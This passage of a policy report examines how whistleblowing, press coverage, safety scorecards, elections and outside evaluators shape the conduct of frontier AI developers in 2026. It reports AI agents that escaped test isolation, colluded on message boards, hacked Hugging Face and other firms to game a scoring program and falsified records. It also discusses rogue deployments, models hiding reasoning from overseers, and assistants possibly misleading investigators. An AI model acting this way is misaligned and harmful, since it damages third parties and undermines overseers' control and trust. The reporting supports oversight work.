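The signatories made few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the newspaper article that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might have kept them from saying more. That is plausible, but outsiders could not tell whether the signatories were withholding serious evidence or had little evidence to share.

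### Who learned what in 2026

In 2026, the news was mostly about models that had broken into other organisations' systems. Victims and companies, rather than whistleblowers, were often the first to report these break-ins. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced its breach on July 16, before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and that OpenAI came forward on July 21.

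One of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies in May 2026, during a test run by an outside security firm, Irregular. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Irregular alerted Google at the end of July. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google informed the three companies and federal authorities. It did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents in September, and it confirmed them on September 18.

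Google said the incidents had caused no harm and so did not warrant public disclosure. It compared them to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google also did not regard the incidents as misalignment, because the model stopped each time it identified the target as real. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, replied that models were going beyond their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks.

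The Journal's questions ended Google's public silence, but there is little sign that they made its testing safer. Google said it had worked with Irregular to change the testing process, and the coverage does not credit the newspaper for that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents, so the Journal's reporting mainly helped people who could not otherwise have known how widespread the problem was.

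On September 28, the Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The story showed OpenAI being cautious rather than exposing a failure. Without it, outsiders might have known only that a model was late.

An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not warn the affected agency until almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

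| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who learned of the breach | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | Nobody, as far as the documents show | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, who found an email OpenAI had sent the day before | 84 |
| September 15 | The Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and security agency | 88 |
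| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute | 92 |

OpenAI's team found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company then took at least 29 days to notify the agency. It said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent its warning to a mailbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

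In late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach while at the United Nations in New York and complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that, by Albanese's account, Altman acknowledged to him that OpenAI's procedures "were not up to scratch here". The government set up a taskforce, which is also considering whether anyone committed an offence. OpenAI has said it found no evidence that patients' records were accessed.

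A whistleblower could have shortened only part of this delay. For up to 54 days, apparently nobody knew about the breach, so only better monitoring could have helped. In the weeks after August 12, OpenAI employees knew and the agency did not, so an employee could have reported it.

Officials also wanted a say in whether the news came out. On September 18, a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether OpenAI planned to publish. The agency's security chief said he would seek a promise from OpenAI not to publish without mutual agreement. Governments can have good reasons for this, since publicity may draw attackers to an unfixed weakness. But it means that information given to officials may not reach the public. Most of the detail came out on November 23, when the government tabled the documents in parliament at a senator's request.

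### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws make it safer for an insider to talk, usually by banning retaliation and cancelling contracts that would keep the person silent. They differ in whom they cover and what a person may report.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union rules | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending in November 2026 |
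| Who | Employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
| For what | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A security vulnerability, a breach of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
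| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate | The employer or a public authority and, under some conditions, the public | Federal officials, Congress, and managers who can investigate |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law protects people who report such risks even when the danger is not illegal, which partly addresses the complaint in the Right to Warn letter. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send regular updates to the person who made the report.

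However, this part of the law covers few people. It does not protect contractors, or an engineer who discovers a problem outside her own job. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but mainly when they report breaches of the law. Neither law gives employees a clear right to take a safety concern to a journalist.

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. A person may go public if they have already reported to the authorities and received no proper response in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. The directive also protects a person who discloses a trade secret if they reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal the breach. These protections go further than California's because they can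 cover a disclosure to a newspaper. But they apply only to breaches of the law, and they offer less to an employee in San Francisco, where much of the industry works.

The federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people in the United States than SB 53 does. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in that Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

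A ban on retaliation protects employees less when retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to other staff.

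SB 53 is meant to make retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This rule might not have helped the OpenAI executive, because her reported concerns probably do not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

### Evidence from other industries

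Nobody has run a controlled study of how press coverage changes the conduct of AI developers. Two studies of other American industries come closest.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examines press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety rules. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

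Workplaces fined just above the cutoff are probably similar to those fined just below it, but only those above it get the publicity. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each group. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, approximates a random experiment for cases near the cutoff.

After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. In Johnson's 2017 draft, the drop was 1.7 violations, which implies that they would otherwise have had about 2.3. Serious accidents nearby also became less common, so the improvement went beyond paperwork. The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one release does. The draft's estimate was 40 or more, so the direction of the result is more certain than the exact number.

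Employers improved in places with strong unions but not in places with weak ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The most likely explanation is that bad publicity gives workers an argument, but employers give way only if the workers also have bargaining power.

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021), in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, studied the effect of losing press scrutiny, using 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 facilities owned by publicly listed companies between 2000 and 2017. In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations at facilities in the area rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, relative to the change at facilities elsewhere over the same period. The larger rise in penalties may mean that violations became more serious rather than much more common.

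A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and tempt companies to cut corners. To rule this out, Heese and colleagues looked at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, which took classified advertising income from newspapers, and again found more misconduct. The effect appeared mainly at prominent companies and in counties with only one local paper. The study counts only violations that regulators detected, so the true increase may be larger. Heese and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier research on the press has produced mixed findings. One study found that Russian companies improved their governance after critical coverage in the British and American press, while another found that American companies did not change executives' pay in response to coverage.

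Johnson's finding about unions is the most useful for AI. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but they may have similar power over their employers because they are scarce and can easily find other jobs. The exit-agreement case fits this explanation. It also suggests that publicity will work best on issues staff care about, and less well where staff share the company's wish to move fast.

The size of the effects is unlikely to carry over to frontier AI. OSHA's releases described cases where an inspector had confirmed that an employer broke a written rule. Reporters covering AI developers rarely have either a clear rule or an inspector's findings. Employers near a factory named in a release also knew what to fix, but a developer that reads about a rival's escaped agent may not know how to prevent the same failure.

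The newspaper study suggests that one more outlet adds little when others already cover a company. Reporters from all over the world cover frontier developers, but they lack insiders who can talk to them safely. Legal protection for sources may therefore achieve more than additional coverage.

### The penalty on candour

Publicity may also hurt the wrong companies. A developer that looks for failures and publishes them gives reporters material, while one that keeps quiet can look safer than it is. If the first developer suffers for publishing its failures, others will learn to disclose less.

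Events in September 2026 offer some support for this worry. On September 16, while Google was still silent about Gemini, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six new incidents. OpenAI later faced a government taskforce over the Medicare breach, which it had found and reported itself. It might have faced no inquiry if it had never reviewed its old records.

But Albanese's anger was about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI had left the case out of its September 16 disclosures. Tom's Hardware notes that under the new framework, incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", which would explain the omission. So the case is better evidence that companies are penalized for disclosing slowly than that they are penalized for disclosing at all. Google's silence also drew criticism once the Journal exposed it, partly because its rivals had already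 come forward. Nobody appears to have measured whether candid AI companies lose more customers or recruits than secretive ones.

A little arithmetic shows when silence pays. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company D. If it stays silent, someone else exposes the incident with probability p, and the company then pays a larger cost, C. Leaving conscience aside, the company does better to report only if

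D < pC

If the company loses 10 by reporting and 20 if it is exposed, it will report only when the chance of exposure is above one half. If that chance is 20%, it loses only 4 on average by staying silent.

Supporters of mandatory disclosure reply that a legal duty removes this advantage. A fine for concealment, F, changes the condition to

D < p(C + F)

With a 20% chance of exposure, the fine has to exceed 30 before a company is better off reporting. If whistleblowers and reporters raise that chance to 40%, any fine above 5 is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why disclosure rules and protection for insiders work better together. A duty that binds every company may also lower D, the harm a company suffers from reporting, because readers can compare companies fairly and a single report no longer makes the company that filed it look unusually careless.

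The reply has two weaknesses. First, a reporting duty covers only what the law defines as reportable. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an intrusion like Gemini's would probably fall outside it. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would create a federal system for reporting AI safety incidents, but Lau and colleagues describe it as voluntary, in which case developers would still benefit from staying silent.

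The second weakness is that a company can't report what it hasn't found, so a duty to disclose could even discourage a developer from carrying out the kind of review that uncovered the Medicare breach. Johnson's employers could not avoid exposure this way, because OSHA's inspectors found the violations whether or not the employers had looked for them.

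## Scorecards, open letters and public campaigns

Bad publicity hurts a developer only if it changes what other people do. Researchers may turn down its job offers, staff may protest, customers may leave, investors may ask for better terms, and voters may elect legislators who want to regulate it. Campaigners try to provoke these reactions by grading companies, collecting signatures, holding protests and spending money on elections.

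### Whose opinion counts

A frontier developer probably depends most on its researchers and engineers, who are hard to replace. They hear about a controversy early and can act on it within days. OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back in 2023, and the exit agreements were so damaging in 2024 because they threatened employees' equity. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million gift to a political group amid heavy criticism from employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But none of these disputes was about slowing down a model, and employees who own shares could lose money if their company falls behind.

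Investors are nearly as important, because a developer can't pay for its computing power without them. Most of them want growth, though, so they are likely to press for safety only when an accident or a new law threatens their returns. Customers can switch products quickly, but they can judge a model's usefulness far more easily than its safety. Voters act slowly and only through legislators, but a law can bind every company at once.

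### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute describes the purpose of its AI Safety Index as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether independent experts can test a model before release | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
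| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety tests | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether measurable thresholds trigger specific responses | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether the company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | The quality of the whistleblowing policy | B (Anthropic) |
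| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | B+ (Anthropic) |

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, news reports and test results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely disclose, such as their whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey.

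Seven reviewers then graded the companies. Five are AI researchers: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

The institute converts the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score. Because every domain counts equally, a company with a poor plan for controlling superhuman AI can still raise its overall score by publishing more information. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, despite a D+ for existential safety.

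### Whether graded companies improved

The Future of Life Institute has published comparable overall scores in each of its last three editions.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
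| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (fail) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (fail) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (fail) |

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's score rose and the other seven companies' scores fell. Over a full year, however, scores rose for six of the seven companies included in all three editions, although Anthropic's rose by only 0.02. The exception was xAI, whose score almost halved.

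Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped by 0.03 points, apparently because the institute rounds down and a C+ starts at 2.3. The panel also gained a member, and the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use. Both new indicators are in the current harms category, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades rose, so they don't explain why those companies' overall scores fell.

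One weakness of the index is that a company can evidently give up its most demanding promise and still earn a better grade for its safety framework. Anthropic's grade in that domain rose from C+ to B- after it had dropped its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that one reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed.

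Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half the companies now answer it, while few showed any interest at first. But answering a questionnaire takes little effort, and xAI has stopped doing it. Meta's rise isn't clear evidence of the survey's influence either. The company published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after its leadership changed.

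Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, reported that companies' average score on the university's transparency scorecard fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new criteria and added four low-scoring companies, which may explain part of the fall.

### Objections to the grades

One objection is that the Future of Life Institute both grades companies and campaigns on AI. It organised the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, and its indicators include whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Krueger called companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the institute published with the grades.

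The institute replies that it chose reviewers for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they grade against fixed standards. It publishes the evidence and survey answers so critics can check them, but it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. Other researchers have found a similar order at the top. Stelling and colleagues ranked Anthropic first on safety frameworks, and Wang and colleagues put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead on the White House commitments. The ranking of the leaders is therefore more trustworthy than the letter grades, which depend on how strict the reviewers are.

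Critics can also object that the index grades what companies report rather than what they do. The institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are true. It cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A careful company that discloses little could score worse than a careless one that publishes a lot.

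The reviewers do consider some conduct. Although Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also considered lawsuits and other reports of harm. But the evidence for the July 2026 edition ends before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, so the grades omit one of the year's most important safety failures.

Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights. Its customers can adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need, and it argued that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to any test that assumes the developer controls how people use its model, but it doesn't excuse Mistral for lacking the safety framework it promised to publish when it signed the 2024 Seoul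 summit commitments.

### Three appeals for restraint

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No major developer announced the pause, and Musk launched xAI that July. The letter brought the idea of a pause to a wide public, but its signatories could not make companies comply.

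The October 2025 superintelligence statement went further, calling for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support.

By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had counted six Anthropic employees, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind among the signatories, but none of those companies' leaders. Z.ai's chief executive signed, but his company still received an F for existential safety, and the reviewers objected that its plan was simply to follow government guidance.

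In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal for slower progress at the frontier. Only 15 employees of the three leading developers had signed the superintelligence statement. People who build AI may find it easier to support a call for pacing than a ban, though the two groups are not directly comparable because the later appeal drew on more firms. Employees also have more influence over developers than the general public does, because companies need their labour.

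Two months later, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title, and Altman agreed with its central idea. The employees may have influenced them, but in June, before the appeal came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing down if other major developers did the same.

### Protests, boycotts and data centres

Even small protests can draw attention to a company's conduct. In June 2025, the campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a promised safety report. That September, activists held hunger strikes outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. They wanted the companies to stop racing to build more powerful AI, but neither agreed.

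Boycotts are easy to join, because a customer can switch chatbots in minutes. In early 2026, the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly over Brockman's political donations. But many people who cancel will pay another frontier developer instead, so a boycott can punish one company without slowing the industry.

Opponents of data centres have had far more success. They won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the American elections of November 2026, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. People complained about electricity bills, water use and environmental damage, and many also distrusted the technology companies.

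These votes could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. They are a poor way to make development safer, because a careful company that needs a new data centre faces the same opposition as a careless one. They may also move construction to places that welcome it. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, opposed a national ban in a Newsweek webinar that Mills reports on, and said that parts of the country want the economic development.

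### What voters want, and how much they care

Most Americans are worried about AI, and many want it to advance more slowly. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled Americans in September 2026. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

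| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 US adults, margin of error 2.5 points | Whether to slow AI development or stop it | Most want it slower; very few want it stopped completely |
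| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | US adults on Ipsos's survey panel | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Midterm voters | How much did data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" factor |

The table paraphrases the question wording from press reports. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of hacking and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People who want a slowdown may therefore be thinking of their jobs rather than a catastrophe.

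These results also do not show how much people would give up to slow AI down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans also want the United States to develop AI faster than China. A government may have to choose between slowing AI down and outpacing China, even if the same people want both.

The polls also seem to differ on how much AI mattered in the elections. In the NBC poll described in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, more than half of voters considered data centres at least a major factor. Yet Mills reports that Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal told the Newsweek webinar that AI ranked last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%.

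Both findings can be right. A voter can call several issues important when a pollster asks about each, but can choose only one when asked what mattered most. Data centres are a local planning issue as well as an AI issue. AI probably matters enough to voters for candidates to avoid looking friendly to the industry, but few people vote mainly on how a developer tests its models.

### Money on both sides of the 2026 elections

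AI companies and their investors also tried to influence voters, mainly through super PACs. These are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The best-known network on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. Its main donors include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. NOTUS, a political news site, reported that the network and its allied groups raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its opponents on AI policy object particularly to its plan for those rules to override state laws.

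Its supporters argue that a single set of rules would spare companies from following a different law in each state and would help the United States stay ahead in AI. Zac Moffatt, one of the network's strategists, told the Daily Caller News Foundation (*So Much For 'Leading The Future'*) that the country could keep its lead while "advancing responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities". Critics doubt that the industry wants effective rules. According to Mills, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said in the Newsweek webinar that the industry's message amounts to asking for regulation that doesn't do too much. Many states' rights advocates also object that if Congress overrides state laws before passing strong rules of its own, developers will face fewer binding rules.

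Public First campaigns for stricter oversight. Anthropic and Amodei are among its funders, so this pressure comes partly from inside the industry. Anthropic could benefit from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, although it would have to follow them too.

NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats.

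The networks opposed each other directly in June, in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, although one result can't show how many votes the spending changed.

But the victory also mobilised people who wanted stricter rules. After the race, OpenAI's employees turned against Brockman's second donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

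The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. The industry's largest spending in the November election supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Two committees spent $4.8 million on her behalf, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Republicans did badly across the country, so AI was only one possible reason for Graham's loss. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost.

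Winning candidates may still take positions that disappoint their donors. Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting him. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails.

Even so, the industry's network has the easier task in Congress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome determined opposition, so 41 senators can block a law that most voters want. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future told advocates of regulation that they would need a broad coalition to pass anything.

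## Independent evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check some of the claims that the Future of Life Institute has to take on trust when it grades developers. Developers let these evaluators test unreleased models and, in a few recent cases, work in company offices and read internal records.

### What an outside evaluation consists of

Evaluators need access to a model and some right to publish what they find. Access may be limited to sending questions to an unreleased model for a few days, or it may also include the model's unedited reasoning, a version without safety filters, the company's own test results and conversations with its staff. The evaluators run tests, such as giving the model a long programming task or trying to get past the software that monitors it. They compare the results with the developer's claims and write up their findings. Their agreement with the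 company determines how much of the write-up the public can read.

Evaluators who have only a week may not have time to design a second test when the first gives a strange result. Those with excellent access but no right to publish can inform only the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too. They need to keep some test questions private, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass.

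Some useful evaluations involve no new tests. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that its own research had shown such surveys rarely get accurate answers easily. Despite this criticism, METR went on to review two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, in October and November.

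### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model's final checkpoint, the version the developer was about to release. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of the final checkpoint miss serious risks.

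Testing a model just before its release can miss risks for three reasons. First, the model can do damage while the company is using it internally, long before release. It might start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, which researchers call a rogue deployment, or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testing the model can't show whether the company monitors every place where the model runs, or what staff do after an alarm. Third, models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

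METR had made a similar argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It accepted that tests before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for cyberattacks. But it called for developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, partly because training a model is much harder to reverse than using or releasing it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later let METR examine the risk from internal use for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. METR judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected shutting them down to become harder within months. This judgement was about what the agents could do,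 but it came two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Apollo would also have outsiders examine the training itself. In Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), it describes how a model might develop a harmful goal midway through training and express it openly in its reasoning. Later training could then remove the visible signs while leaving the goal in place. An outsider who tested only the final checkpoint would see nothing wrong. Apollo proposes three kinds of check:

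- **Checkpoint tests:** evaluators test versions of the model saved at different points in training.
- **Data inspections:** evaluators examine the examples, tasks and scoring programs that the developer used for training.
- **Process reviews:** the developer gives evaluators a record of what went wrong during training and how it responded.

The third check addresses a problem that sensible decisions can cause. Engineers who notice alarming statements in a model's reasoning may add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this repeatedly may teach the model to hide what it previously wrote down. A record of the changes would let a reviewer spot the pattern.

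Apollo says outsiders could do this work while training continues, so it doesn't have to delay a release. Apollo plans to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the argument. It also admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet observed a model developing the stable, hidden goals it worries about.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of scrutiny

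In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate, and hundreds broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. OpenAI says it took another week to trace the attack to its agents, and by then Hugging Face had made the breach public.

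On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI limited them to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had just proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misconduct. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in the analysis.

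OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, from a search designed to find every agent that had used the main message board. The extra material corrected some misunderstandings. For example, the investigators had thought that the name of an agent that coordinated much of the activity was the name of a project phase.

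They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents wanted to trick the program that scored their test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. Some ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, yet over 90% of the agents already active on the board quickly joined in. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments. The agents also had a reason to cheat, since an estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way.

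The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents involved because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They also had to request data from OpenAI because they could not search its systems themselves. To check what they received, they took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board.

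The investigators also had too many long transcripts to read themselves. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore relied on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the assistants had deliberately misled them.

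The agreed questions left out much of what an outsider would need to judge whether the same thing could happen again. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The scope also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training from May and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, both of which OpenAI had reported. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months.

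OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR and Redwood said that, apart from the gaps they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected their judgement in drafting and editing.

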